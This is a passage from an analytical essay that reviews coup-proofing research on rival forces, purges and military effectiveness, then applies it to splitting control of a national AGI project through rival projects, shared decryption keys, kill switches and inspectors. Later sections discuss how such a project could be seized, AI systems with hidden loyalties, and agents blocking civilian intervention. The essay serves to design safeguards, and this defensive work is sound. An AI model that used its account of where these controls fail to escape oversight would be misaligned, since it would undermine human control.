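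The same problem affects the finding that counterbalancing does not deter coup attempts. It may deter some, with the benefit hidden because the rulers who use it were in more danger to begin with. Ghana provides evidence of motive, since its officers worried about the new forces and acted to protect the army from them. So counterbalancing does provoke some attempts, but it is uncertain how often this happens and how much of the rise in attempts it explains.

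### From coup to civil war

Coup attempts seldom turn into civil wars, but De Bruin found that an armed counterweight makes this more likely. For example, the book compares two coups in the Dominican Republic. The 1963 coup removed an elected president without bloodshed. The 1965 coup split the armed forces and became a civil war, in which the United States intervened with thousands of troops.

De Bruin argues that counterbalancing risks escalation because it changes what soldiers and police expect to gain or lose from a successful coup, which can give them reason to keep fighting. A guard's resistance helps if the plotters give up in the first few hours. If they persist, the capital contains two armed forces that cannot safely surrender. A ruler cannot easily get this resistance without the risk of escalation, because both come from the same incentive.

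This trade-off may be acceptable to the ruler, who could otherwise face exile or death, but it is much less clearly good for everyone else. In most of the statistics, a bloodless coup that succeeds counts as a failure of counterbalancing and a failed coup that starts a war counts as a success, although many citizens would prefer the bloodless coup.

### Why other studies reach different results

Some studies have found that counterbalancing reduces coup attempts, some that it reduces only successes, and others that it does neither. Powell's own findings conflict. The abstract of Powell's 2012 journal article, *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, describes counterbalancing and generous funding as effective deterrents. Sudduth reports that in this article, a larger paramilitary force relative to the army reduced both attempts and successes, while the effective number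 of forces had no effect. But in Powell's dissertation, completed that December, neither measure of counterbalancing reduced attempts, and the number of forces had the largest effect of all on success.

Differences in the data probably account for much of this. The article covers 1961 to 2000, while the dissertation continues to 2008. The dissertation's measures also cover different periods: 1964 to 2008 for the paramilitary share, 1970 to 1999 for the number of ground forces, and 1966 to 1986 for the combined index. Early records often omit countries with small armies, many of them African, including some of the most coup-prone states. Coup attempts are rare enough that dropping a few dozen countries or a decade can easily change a result.

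The measures also describe different things. Powell gives the example of Togo and Kenya, which each had one paramilitary force able to fight on the ground. Togo's had 750 members and faced an army more than ten times its size, while Kenya's General Service Unit was a quarter as large as the army. A simple count of these forces is one for both countries. If Togo's army were exactly ten times the size of its paramilitary force, paramilitaries would make up about 9 per cent of the country's personnel, compared with 20 per cent in Kenya. The effective number of forces would be about 1.2 in Togo and 1.5 in Kenya, a smaller gap than the difference between the two paramilitary forces would suggest. De Bruin's data on individual forces allow a finer comparison.

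In a 2015 study that Sudduth summarises, Böhmelt and Pilster found no relationship between counterbalancing and whether coups succeed, but a U-shaped relationship with coup attempts. Attempts were most common where there was very little counterbalancing or a great deal of it, and least common in between. One possible reason is that a second force deters plotters, while a fifth or sixth mostly adds another armed group with its own grievances and ambitions.

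If that shape is right, it could explain why other researchers find no effect on attempts. For example, if the yearly risk of an attempt were 6 per cent with one force, 3 per cent with two equal forces and 6 per cent with three, a straight line fitted through those points would be flat. A researcher might conclude that the number of forces makes no difference, even though moving from one force to two had halved the risk. The lack of any relationship with success is harder to reconcile with De Bruin's work and Powell's dissertation. These findings conflict, and the difference in measures is only a possible explanation.

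Albrecht and Eibl (2018) argue that how well counterbalancing prevents coups depends on who is plotting. Using data on the Middle East and North Africa, they separated coups by elite officers from coups by lower-ranking combat officers. Counterbalancing and spending a larger share of the budget on defence were more effective at preventing coups by elite officers. Higher social spending and political liberalisation reduced the risk from combat officers, but liberalisation made elite officers more likely to mount a coup.

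This makes sense if a general needs to recruit other commanders, which a divided command prevents, while a captain relies on surprise and a few loyal companies. In a study that combines the two kinds of coup, the average effect would depend on how many of each it included. Coups from below, which counterbalancing handles less well, may also be more drastic. Albrecht and Koehler found that coups from the top tend to rearrange the ruling coalition and preserve the authoritarian system, whereas successful coups from below can bring the system down.

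*The Myth of Coup-proofing* (Albrecht) raises a broader objection, using data on the same region from 1950 to 2013. Coups became less common over that period, but rulers also stayed in office much longer, and their risk of being overthrown by a coup during their tenure stayed constant, even if they had taken extensive precautions. Albrecht concludes that coup-proofing ends series of repeated coups and gives rulers more time, but doesn't remove officers' general readiness to act. Attempts came either just after a change of ruler or late in a very long reign, when the ruler was a lame duck. They succeeded more often when the central military leadership supported them.

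Coups can become rarer while each ruler's risk stays the same, if rulers stay in power longer. If one ruler in four falls to a coup and each ruler lasts five years, a country will have eight rulers and about two coups in forty years. If each lasts twenty years, it will have two rulers and, on average, half a coup, so the risk per year is three quarters lower. Most of the other studies measure risk per year, so Albrecht's result contradicts them less than the title suggests. It does count against the idea that a ruler who has survived for decades has solved the problem.

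Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D'État*, tested whether any result survives changes in the statistical model. They used extreme bounds analysis, in which researchers run a model many times with different combinations of other variables to see which effects persist. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* reports that the study covered 66 factors from earlier research and three million versions of the model.

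In a short review of De Bruin's book, Gutmann wrote that this research had "left me unimpressed with the ability of counterbalancing to prevent coups", and called that consistent with De Bruin's findings. It does fit the finding on coup attempts. On coup success, Gutmann wanted to see how the results change with different indicators of counterbalancing, and regretted that the book did not compare old and new measures. This criticism seems right, because nobody can say how much of the disagreement comes from the measures and how much from the data until someone tests the competing measures on the same countries and years.

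The evidence that counterbalancing makes coups fail is fairly good. Two separately built datasets and a set of case studies support the claim, and Böhmelt and Pilster's study is the main result against it. The evidence that counterbalancing deters coup attempts is weak, and any deterrent effect may depend on how many forces there are and who is plotting.

### Rulers who counterbalance after a failed coup

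Many rulers have managed to build counterweights despite the risk. Kyzym (2025), in *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*), suggests that timing is part of the explanation, arguing that dictators are more likely to increase counterbalancing after a coup against them has failed.

Kyzym tested how failed coups affect counterbalancing using difference-in-differences. This method takes the change in counterbalancing in regimes that survived a coup attempt and subtracts the change over the same period in regimes that had none. For example, if the effective number of forces rose from 1.8 to 2.3 in the first group and from 1.8 to 2.0 in the second, the estimated effect of the failed coup would be 0.3. The method assumes that both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, which is hard to be sure of because coups tend to happen in regimes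 already in trouble. Kyzym found a statistically significant but moderate effect, and also used the cases of Sierra Leone and Turkey to check that the explanation is plausible.

Earlier work on purges fits this account. Koga argued in *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships* that both failed coups and coups that bring in a new dictator temporarily leave the elite less able to coordinate against the ruler. Data on 438 dictators in 110 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003 supported the idea that dictators use this opportunity to purge rivals. After a failed coup, the boldest plotters may be dead, in prison or abroad, and the remaining officers have good reason not to look disloyal by objecting to a new guard.

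Kyzym's result shows when rulers build counterweights, but does not establish that building them then is safe. Powell estimates that a state that had a coup in the previous year has a 38 per cent chance of another in the current year. The chance falls to 17 per cent after five years without a coup and about 5 per cent after ten. Rulers are therefore most likely to create a new force when the risk of a coup is already unusually high. This makes De Bruin's concession about cause and effect more important, because some of the attempts that follow a new counterweight may result from an earlier crisis. A study would have to account very fully for recent coups to distinguish these attempts from ones the counterweight provoked.

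The lesson about timing for a national AGI project is an inference from Ghana as much as from Kyzym's data. Nkrumah's officers acted because they had money, recruits and status to lose. A counterbalancing agency added five years into the project would take computing power and authority from people who already had them, which an agency set up at the founding would not do. Adding the agency after a failed attempt to seize power would be politically easier, as it was for these dictators, but the first attempt might succeed.

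### Which states and which coups the findings cover

De Bruin limits the book to traditional military coups, leaving out insurrections and self-coups. It also concentrates on countries where norms against coups are weaker than in the United States. In a November 2020 interview with Hamilton College, De Bruin said that the American military has professional ethics and an internalised norm against intervening in politics, and that Donald Trump's refusal to accept electoral defeat was better described as democratic backsliding than as a coup attempt.

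A year later, De Bruin told an interviewer that Trump's efforts to remain in office had exposed some limits in how scholars divide up the subject. If starting again, De Bruin might have been more explicit about what the findings do and do not imply for other kinds of military intervention, and about how counterbalancing works in a country like the United States today.

Counterbalancing is worth less where norms against coups are strong, which the statistics cannot capture. Halving a coup's chance of success is worth a great deal in a country where officers attempt one every few years. If they have never attempted one, a new armed force would reduce very little risk, but it would still cost money and might still cause resentment. An American AGI project would fall outside the evidence both because of these norms and because several of the people who might seize it are not soldiers.

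## What coup-proofing does to armies in war

Coup-proofing usually makes an army worse at fighting other armies. Most of the evidence comes from rulers who used several measures at once, and it most clearly links the harm to purges, promotions based on loyalty, and limits on training and communication. It is much less clear that a second or third armed force does great damage without those measures.

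### Four practices that fear of a coup distorts

*The Dictator's Army*, by the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge (2015), explains why some dictatorships' armies fight well and others badly in terms of their practices in promotion, training, command and information. Her *Different Threats, Different Militaries* (2016) describes how each practice differs between rulers who want to win wars and those who mainly want to prevent coups.

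An army built for war promotes officers who do well in battle or in exercises, and removes those who do badly. Rulers who fear a coup prefer officers from the right family, sect or party. Talmadge argues that these rulers often also hold officers back for proving able. An officer who wins battles can also organise a plot, and probably has troops who would follow.

Realistic training lets soldiers practise combining infantry, tanks and artillery before combat, but it also gives plotters an excuse to move armed units close to the capital. Rulers who fear a coup therefore restrict live firing and limit how many units can exercise together. Quinlivan thought good training could help prevent coups by making officers cautious, but Talmadge finds that rulers often restrict it, so they evidently don't trust it to have that effect.

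Armies built for war let field commanders act without waiting for headquarters, and give each unit only one commander. A commander with this freedom could turn a unit against the government before anyone noticed. To prevent this, rulers centralize even tactical decisions, set up private lines of command to important units, and rotate officers so that troops do not grow attached to them. The army then reacts slowly, and officers may receive conflicting orders.

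Coup-proofing also makes it harder for an army to share information. Units in battle need to tell each other what the enemy is doing and report failures to their superiors, but officers who meet to share battlefield reports could use the meeting to plan a coup. So rulers restrict contact between units and plant informers among the officers, and the officers learn not to report bad news to their superiors.

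Rulers may accept all this even when they have a strong foreign enemy because, according to Talmadge, a coup gives a ruler no second chance, while a war usually lasts long enough for a government to adapt. Talmadge expects the worst distortions where political institutions are weak and officers have a history of conflict with the government.

### Iraq against Iran

Iraq's war with Iran, from 1980 to 1988, is an especially useful case because the Iraqi army's performance changed a great deal under the same ruler. *Explaining Military Effectiveness* (Talmadge 2011), a doctoral thesis, finds that Saddam Hussein began the war with nearly every harmful coup-proofing practice in place. He promoted officers for loyalty, severely limited training, reserved decisions for himself, split the chain of command beneath him, and used an intelligence apparatus to watch his own forces.

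Iraq invaded Iran on 22 September 1980. It had far more and better weapons, and stronger allies, but by mid-1982 Iran had recovered most of the land it had lost. Iran then invaded Iraq, and for the next five years the two armies fought mainly on Iraqi soil. Iraq held most of its territory, with heavy losses, but could not drive the Iranians out, and in 1986 it lost the Faw peninsula in the far south.

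Saddam made his first exceptions to the controls in 1982 and many more after 1986, apparently because he had decided that Iran was a greater danger to his rule than his enemies at home. He changed all four practices for the Republican Guard, which came close to Talmadge's model of an army built for war. He kept control of the army but now used that control to improve how it fought. He still helped choose senior officers, studied field reports, and asked about individual brigades and even platoons.

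Starting in late 1987, Iraq launched five counteroffensives in quick succession. In the first half of 1988 it regained nearly all the territory it had lost in the previous five years, and in August Iran accepted a ceasefire on essentially the terms Iraq had offered in 1982. By then at least 105,000 Iraqis and 200,000 Iranians had died in battle.

Other things changed besides the looser controls. *Saddam's Qadissiya*, a doctoral thesis on how Iraq fought the war, describes how the army gradually and painstakingly improved its doctrine, equipment and morale. Iraq also imported about $42 billion of weapons during the war, compared with Iran's $11 billion, and its regular army grew from 200,000 soldiers to 805,000. Meanwhile, Iran's army was getting worse. Its regular units, which had trained with Americans in the 1970s, fought better in the early battles than its revolutionary volunteers did,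 but Iran's leaders gave the volunteers the credit and tightened political control over the regulars.

Talmadge's best reply is that the Republican Guard eventually fought noticeably better than other Iraqi units in the same war. More weapons for the whole army, or a weaker Iran, would not explain that gap. But the guard had drawn capable officers from the regular army, so part of the gap may exist only because Saddam had moved his best people into one force.

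The army performed poorly again in 1991 and 2003. *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (Talmadge 2013) argues that Saddam's view of the threats he faced helps explain both this decline and the gains late in the war with Iran. This makes sense if he saw the guard's new skills as more dangerous to him once Iran had stopped fighting. How the troops fought is better evidence of the army's problems than the defeats themselves, because Iraq would almost certainly have lost to the United States and its allies anyway. In 1991, some Iraqi units surrendered as soon as they met the enemy while others stood and fought, so the army's problems varied between units.

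### North and South Vietnam

Talmadge also compares North and South Vietnam, which had similar populations, levels of wealth and colonial histories. Ngo Dinh Diem, who led the South from 1955, survived an assassination attempt, a coup attempt and the bombing of his palace by two of his own pilots before a coup overthrew him in November 1963. Nguyen Van Thieu, who later became president, had taken part in coup plotting and was just as afraid of being overthrown in a coup.

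Both men ran the army accordingly. In 1957 the head of the American advisory group reported that South Vietnam was transferring efficient officers to other duties. Under Diem, a secret party placed so many informers on senior staffs that some generals hesitated to plan real operations with those staffs. In the first half of 1969, with the country at war, 66 per cent of its manoeuvre battalions did no training and only 4 per cent trained for a month or more.

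The North also kept its army under close political control. Its ruling party put political officers even in small units, and its security police watched commanders. But the party leadership and the officer corps overlapped, the country had no history of coups, and its rulers had no need to keep the army weak. Political officers left combat decisions to the military commander, promotions came to depend more on military skill than on ideology, and units met to discuss their mistakes. The contrast suggests that close political control need not ruin an army if its purpose is to make the army fight.

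The South's 1st Division was an exception. It was stationed near the border with the North, where it faced heavy attacks and was too far from Saigon to be of much use in a coup. Thieu gave it to Ngo Quang Truong, a skilled commander with no interest in politics, who chose battalion commanders for their ability and held regular, realistic exercises. In Talmadge's analysis of the major battles, the division fought about as well as northern units. American support and the lack of communist indoctrination don't explain why it did better than the rest of the southern army, because both were common to the whole army. Truong's talent might explain it, although letting a talented officer command is also one of the practices Talmadge is testing.

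Talmadge does not count another southern success, at Xuan Loc in April 1975, for or against the theory. As the rest of the army collapsed, the 18th Division killed more than 2,000 attackers in four days while its own casualties were in the low hundreds. Its commander was clearly able, and Thieu did not interfere with him, but Talmadge could not establish whether the commander got his post through merit or luck.

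### Losses in battle and defeat in war

Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, tested statistically whether coup-proofing makes armies less effective. They argued that it reduces soldiers' leadership and initiative and makes it harder for units to work together. Sudduth explains that they paired attackers with defenders and calculated how many attackers were killed for each defender killed. If 600 attackers and 300 defenders were killed, for example, the ratio would be 2. They found that this ratio was higher the more an attacker had coup-proofed relative to the defender.

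Comparing the two sides was sensible, because a study that looked at only one side's coup-proofing could miss the damage it does. When two heavily coup-proofed armies fight, as Iraq's and Iran's did, both may fight badly without either losing many more soldiers than the other.

Deaths are an imperfect measure of skill, however. Talmadge points out that an army can lose few soldiers because it is very good or because it runs away, and many because its generals keep repeating a failed attack or because its troops refuse to give up. Comparing the two sides' losses partly solves this problem, since an army that runs away kills few of the enemy. But the ratio also depends on terrain, weapons and which side is attacking, since attackers often lose more soldiers than defenders.

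Narang and Talmadge (2018) found in *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War* that states were substantially less likely to win wars against other states if they had coup-proofed or if their armies had a large domestic role. This held after they accounted for regime type and each side's material strength.

They built a new data set for this because the usual measure of relations between governments and armies, a count of recent coups, can be badly misleading. Neither the United States nor Iraq had had a recent coup when they fought in 1991, so they score the same on that measure. But the American army had a strong norm against taking power, while Saddam had purged anyone who might have been capable of a coup.

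*Healthy Civilian-Military Affairs*, in Chicago Policy Review, describes a data set of wars between states over the last century. It includes answers to thirteen questions about each country at the time of the war, such as whether an intelligence agency watched the army and whether leaders and officers had a regular forum for exchanging information. Armies that excluded officers for reasons other than merit were about three times as likely to lose as armies that did not. Armies that did a lot of domestic administration lost at nearly three times the rate of the others.

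These differences are large, but the practices may not account for all of them. For instance, a government that excludes officers from an ethnic minority may also have soldiers from that minority who would rather not fight for it. Its army might then do badly even if the government began promoting on merit just before the war.

Coup-proofed states may also fight different wars. Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, used global data from 1962 to 2000 to study rulers who start foreign disputes to protect themselves at home. Rulers at greater risk of a coup started more disputes, but this effect shrank as they built up counterweights. If rulers with counterweights start fewer wars of choice, the wars they fight may be harder or easier than average, which would affect how often they win regardless of how good their armies are.

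### How much of the harm comes from counterbalancing

A government could divide an AGI project among agencies without purging or silencing anyone, so only the harm that counterbalancing does by itself is relevant to that plan. Whether even this harm carries over to AI research is a separate question. Purging is different from creating a rival force. *Saddam Hussein and the Iran Iraq War* recounts that in July 1979 Saddam accused 68 leading Baathists, civilian and military, of conspiracy and had 21 of them executed. This removed possible rivals but added no new force to watch the army.

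The measures are hard to separate in the data because the same rulers tend to use all of them. Talmadge's explanation is that even a very good paramilitary force is not certain to beat an effective professional army, so rulers who fear a coup usually weaken the army as well.

Suppose purges raise an army's losses per enemy killed by 50 per cent and a rival force raises them by a further 10 per cent. If all rulers with rival forces carry out purges and no other rulers do, their armies' losses per enemy killed will be 65 per cent higher than those of other armies (1.5 × 1.1 = 1.65). A researcher with data on rival forces but not on purges might attribute the whole difference to the rival forces.

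Pilster and Böhmelt's result may partly reflect coup-proofing measures other than counterbalancing. Powell, who used the same index, describes it as the number of effective ground forces that could credibly fight a coup, so it is meant to measure counterbalancing. But two of the three harms in Pilster and Böhmelt's argument, to leadership and to initiative, are more obviously effects of purges and loyalty promotions than of having a second force.

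Narang and Talmadge's questions distinguish better between coup-proofing measures, and Chicago Policy Review reports that paramilitary organisations and heavily armed police had no significant effect on who won wars. This is the most direct evidence that a state can keep several forces without much harm to its army, but it is not conclusive. A real effect may be too small to detect, and some of those forces may not have counterbalanced the army.

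Iraq's improvement is further evidence that coup-proofing measures other than counterbalancing did most of the harm to military performance. While Iraq's performance was recovering, the Popular Army militia doubled from 250,000 members to 500,000, and the Republican Guard also expanded. The effective number of forces, counting only the militia and the regular army (including the guard), was about 2.0 in 1980 and 1.9 in 1987. Counterbalancing therefore barely changed on this measure, while the guard's promotion, training, command and information practices changed a great deal. However, the guard also took on a much larger combat role in those years, so Iraq was making better use of one of its counterweights.

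Dividing an army still has drawbacks of its own. Powell lists four ways structural coup-proofing weakens a state's forces: rival organisations refuse to cooperate, units cannot act together, purges lower the quality of soldiers, and resources go to the units that protect the ruler. Only the purges are clearly separate from counterbalancing. In Zaire under Mobutu Sese Seko, the services communicated so poorly that the air force once accidentally bombed the country's own troops. Mobutu also refused to send his guard forces beyond the capital, even as rebels marched across the country towards it.

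In South Vietnam, Diem and Thieu kept separate chains of command for the airborne troops, marines and rangers, so that if one of these forces rebelled they could call on the others. This made it hard for any one commander to take over, but it also made it hard for the forces to coordinate against the enemy. Promoting better officers would not have solved this, because the poor coordination came directly from dividing the command.

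*Trading coups for civil war* (Powell 2014) gives more direct evidence that counterweights themselves do harm. Powell argues that African leaders who fear coups weaken the state's forces to protect themselves, and finds that more counterweights significantly increase a state's risk of civil conflict. But causation could also run the other way, since a government that expects a rebellion has good reason to raise militias and armed police.

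A state's reasons for dividing its forces may matter as much as the number of forces it has. *Jumping on the Bandwagon* (Dworschak 2020) distinguishes counterbalancing from "differentiation", in which a state creates separate forces to do different jobs. India, for example, has many separate forces despite a low risk of a coup. It needs heavy conventional forces because of Pakistan and lighter ones to fight insurgents. Tunisia under President Habib Bourguiba kept three well-trained army brigades that could exercise together, and a separate interior ministry force to deal with unrest.

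Dworschak argues that frustration and poor performance come from a government's wish to coup-proof, not from dividing the forces. In a statistical test of what security forces did during uprisings, differentiation made them less likely to defect to the opposition, whereas earlier studies had found that counterbalancing often made defection more likely. This does not show how either kind of army would fight another state, but it matters for fighting an enemy at home. Paine points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that an army can bring down a ruler without a coup by refusing to stop a revolt.

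A counterweight might do less harm to the army's performance in war if the two forces trained together and shared information. Their officers would then get to know each other, which could help them plot together. But if counterweights work mainly by resisting coups, as De Bruin concluded, a ruler could allow a fair amount of contact and keep most of the protection, so long as each force kept its own command and its own reasons to resist. This is an inference from De Bruin's work on coups and has no support yet from studies of war.

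The evidence suggests that counterbalancing alone accounts for less than half of the measured harm, mainly through poor coordination and keeping good troops at home. None of these studies estimates the exact share.

### Rulers who avoid or offset the cost

The political scientist Dan Reiter argued in 2020 that some rulers avoid the trade-off between preventing coups and keeping an effective army. North Vietnam is arguably an example, since its ruling party watched and indoctrinated officers without making them worse at their jobs. But the party had spent decades building institutions that its officers belonged to and accepted. Diem took over South Vietnam when it had almost no working national institutions, so he could not have copied this approach quickly.

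Other rulers apply the harmful measures unevenly. Talmadge expects those who face both a coup and a war to loosen control first over units far from the capital, as Thieu did with the 1st Division. *Capital gains*, a study published in May 2026, starts from the premise that government troops generally fight worse the further they are from the capital, and argues that the size of this effect depends on how much the ruler counterbalances. If so, a single score for a whole army could hide large differences between its units, and the harm a study found would depend partly on where the battles took place.

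Rulers can also leave the army weak and find protection elsewhere. In *Recouping after Coup-Proofing*, Brown, Fariss and McMahon argue that coup-proofing lowers the return on each extra dollar of military spending, so rulers facing a foreign threat look for substitutes. Using global data from 1970 to 2001, they found that rulers who had coup-proofed their armies were more likely to form alliances and to pursue chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Iraq fits this pattern, since it had begun using chemical weapons against Iran by 1983, well before most of Saddam's reforms.

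With these substitutes, a coup-proofed state may be safer from invasion than its army's record suggests. They also make the harm from coup-proofing harder to see, because some of it comes as dangerous weapons or dependence on an ally instead of lost battles. South Vietnam depended on the United States, and American protection reduced the pressure on its leaders to reform the army. As late as the spring of 1975, they believed the Americans would never let their government fall.

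## Three ways to divide control of an AGI project

A ruler divides an army by putting some of its soldiers and weapons under a separate command. An AGI project would have far fewer people than an army, and much of its power would lie in computers, files and the right to approve decisions, so a government would have more choice about how to divide it. The government could set up rival projects, with two or more agencies each holding a complete AI capability. It could run one project under joint authorisation, so that key actions need the consent of several agencies. Or it could leave one agency in charge and create a separate inspector that can examine the project and perhaps halt it, but does not build or run the AI.

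Of the three arrangements, only rival projects closely resemble counterbalancing, because they give a second body comparable power that it can use to resist the first. Joint authorisation lets a second body withhold consent, and an inspector's main role is to find out what the project is doing. The evidence on palace guards and militias therefore applies mostly to rival projects.

### What a government can divide

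Computing power is the part of the project most like an army because it consists of machines in particular buildings, so a government can put one data centre under one agency and the next under another. Whoever controls most of the machines can train new models, so dividing everything else may achieve little if one agency keeps all the hardware. In its study of AI-enabled coups, Forethought warns that senior people in a project may be able to direct extra computing power to their own work.

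Model weights are a file that can be copied exactly, so if two agencies each have a full copy and enough hardware, either can run the model. A government can also encrypt the weights and split the decryption key among agencies so that none can run the model alone.

A government can subject decisions to train a new model or deploy a finished one to votes or vetoes. Deployment has to include use inside the project, because a director who intended to seize power would want the model for AI research, cyber attacks and planning, perhaps months before anyone outside had access to it.

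Evaluation, which means testing what a model can do and how it behaves, is fairly easy to divide because several teams can test the same model without training one themselves. Many people or bodies can also hold the power to halt the project, each able to use it alone. Military use needs separate arrangements because the armed forces might run the project's models on their own equipment, which would keep working if the project's data centres were switched off.

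### Rival projects

Someone who wants to control one rival project needs to capture only its leaders, its machines, and the staff or AI systems that do its work. Using that project to take over the state is harder, because the other agencies still have comparable AI. If they chose to resist, they could defend government networks against cyberattacks, search for hidden loyalties in systems the captured project had supplied, and help the courts and armed forces respond.

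Forethought expects projects of similar ability to be able to monitor each other's AI systems where the stakes are high. Such monitoring would not work if one project had a large lead. In the regimes Quinlivan studied, a parallel force could be much smaller than the army as long as it had good weapons and was near the palace. But an AI project that had fallen well behind might be of little use as a counterweight however many machines it had, and it could fall behind quickly once AI was doing most AI research.

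Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) suggests requiring the leading project to sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. Effective compute measures training effort, counting better algorithms as well as more hardware. This rule would limit the project's lead, though a tenfold gap might still be enough for it to seize power.

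More projects also mean more places where a seizure can start. Suppose that each project has a 10 per cent chance of being captured, independently of the others. With one project and no other safeguard, the chance of a successful seizure is 10 per cent. With two projects, the chance that exactly one is captured is 18 per cent, and the chance that both are is 1 per cent. If the uncaptured project defeats half of the seizures it faces, the total chance of a successful seizure is 9 per cent plus 1 per cent, the same as with one project. With five projects, the chance that at least one is captured is 41 per cent, and the others would have to defeat about three in four seizures to bring the total back to 10 per cent.

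These percentages are invented, but they show how much the arrangement depends on resistance. They also suggest a reason to prefer two or three projects to five or six. That would fit Böhmelt and Pilster's finding that coup attempts were least common where rulers counterbalanced moderately.

Forethought applies the idea of rivals to military AI. It wants several providers of autonomous weapons, so that no provider could carry out a coup using only its own subverted products. But if every provider used the same project's AI, that project could subvert all the products at once, so Forethought recommends that several AI projects supply the systems that design and pilot the weapons. A government that had merged all frontier development into one project could not follow this advice.

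Command of the weapons can be divided too. Forethought suggests keeping the existing chain of command and giving lower-ranking officers control of small groups of autonomous weapons. A general could then use a large force only through human subordinates, any of whom might refuse. This is probably the published safeguard closest to ordinary counterbalancing, because an officer who refused would also have weapons to resist with.

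Coup research has somewhat influenced these proposals. Forethought cites De Bruin's book and thanks De Bruin for comments. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026), a purely theoretical analysis of computing infrastructure run by AI agents, argues that civilian authorities need an independent way to intervene that the agents cannot alter or block, even by acting together. A counterweight needs its own chain of command for much the same reason.

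### Joint authorisation

Agencies can share control of one project by holding something it cannot act without, such as parts of a decryption key. They do not need AI or weapons of their own. Anyone trying to seize the project has to capture enough agencies to reach the required number, or find a way to run the project without them. The agencies can stop a seizure by refusing to cooperate, if enough of them refuse that whoever is attempting it falls short of that number. This is an advantage over a palace guard, whose members may have to risk their lives and fire on fellow soldiers.

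Suppose five agencies each hold a key to the project's most capable model. Over some period, each has a 10 per cent chance of being captured, independently of the others. Separately, each has a 10 per cent chance of being unavailable when a legitimate action needs its consent, perhaps because of a cyber attack or a vacant post.

If any one key is enough, the seizer fails only by capturing none of the five agencies. The chance of that is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so the chance of a seizure is 41 per cent. If the action needs all five keys, the chance of a seizure is 0.1⁵, or 0.001 per cent. If it needs three, the chance is about 0.9 per cent, which is the sum of the chances of capturing exactly three agencies (0.81 per cent), exactly four (0.045 per cent) and all five (0.001 per cent).

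The chance that a legitimate action fails for lack of keys, by contrast, rises with the number of keys required. An action that needs only one key fails only if all five agencies are unavailable, while a single absence blocks an action that needs all five. The last column of the table adds a 2 per cent chance of a shared failure, in which a single cause captures all five agencies at once.

| Keys needed | Chance of seizure | Chance that a legitimate action is blocked | Chance of seizure with a shared failure |
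|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% | 42% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% | 10% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% | 2.0% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% | 2.0% |

Going from three keys to five would make a seizure more than 800 times less likely if there were no shared failure. With the shared failure, the chance of a seizure falls only from 2.8 to 2.0 per cent, while the chance of blocking a legitimate action still rises from 0.9 to 41 per cent. Adding more keys cannot bring the risk of seizure below 2 per cent. The shared cause might be a flaw in key-storage hardware that all five agencies bought from one supplier, or a hidden loyalty in an AI adviser that they all use. A government that already had three independent key-holders would do better to look for such causes than to add keys.

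Nobody knows the real percentages, and agencies would differ in how easy they are to capture. The conclusion holds whenever a shared failure is more likely than the separate capture of several agencies, which seems plausible for agencies of one government.

Halting the project calls for the opposite rule: any one agency should be able to order a halt alone. If a halt needed three keys, someone trying to seize the project could prevent one by capturing three agencies. Under the one-agency rule, they would have to capture or disable all five. The drawback is that a single captured or mistaken agency can stop legitimate work.

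Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) separates the two powers in this way. It proposes nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. If it proves technically feasible, each member would hold part of the encrypted weights, and decrypting them would require agreement from two thirds of the members (six of the nine), so any four could block it. Half the computing power would be in the United States, but the leaders of all nine countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. Both measures are meant to prevent the United States from taking full control once the project had built AGI.

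The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough to decide most matters alone. But decisions about deployment, releasing weights and the basic goals the AI is trained to pursue would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. The plan divides control among countries. The same rules would probably give weaker protection if applied to agencies in Washington, which would be much less independent of one another than national governments are.

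Encryption also protects stored weights better than weights in use. A data centre has to decrypt a model to run it, and someone who controlled the building at that point might not need the keys again. Model locking, which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes as a way to control deployment, has a similar gap. Special chips encrypt the weights during training, and researchers can test the model, but nobody can use it outside an authorised environment unless a third party supplies a key. Locking does not prevent misuse inside the project, so it is a better defence against a thief than against the project's director.

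Hastings-Woodhouse proposes joint authorisation within one government, through the board of technical experts whose decisions would bind the project. Staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe, at a series of checkpoints. These would come before and after the main training run, before the project used a model internally, and before it gave a model access to more data, systems or computing power. The board could approve these steps only by a supermajority. On a board of five, a two-thirds rule would require four votes.

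Stopping would be much easier than going ahead. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run at once, though a longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people. The president could also order a halt alone. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the data centres cut off from outside networks, which rules out a remote off-switch, so orders to halt would go through one designated person. That person should have no contact with the model, because it might be manipulative, and the post could rotate among senior staff. But if someone trying to seize control of the project captured whoever held the post, they might be able to block halts ordered by the president or the technical staff.

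Hastings-Woodhouse designed the board to judge technical safety and excluded concentration of power from the proposals. The board would, as far as possible, leave decisions about the state's strategic use of AI to others. A model that reliably obeyed its director might therefore pass every safety test and still be an excellent tool for seizing power. Because the board is a single institution, its members would also be more likely to fail together than five separate agencies would.

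Forethought would extend joint approval to weapons and research. Large groups of autonomous weapons could act together only on orders approved by several people. Larger changes of objective would need more approvals, and perhaps a court could veto unlawful orders. Inside the project, AI systems could require several people's approval before helping with research that might produce hidden loyalties or remove safeguards. Work that used a lot of computing power would need more approvals.

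Key-holders who share control of the project can also collude to seize it. Forethought raises this danger when discussing who should settle ambiguous cases in the rules AI systems follow. If widely deployed systems deferred completely to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. If a supreme court claimed all the powers of government today, it would probably fail because soldiers would ignore it, whereas AI systems trained to always accept the committee's rulings would comply.

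### A separate inspector

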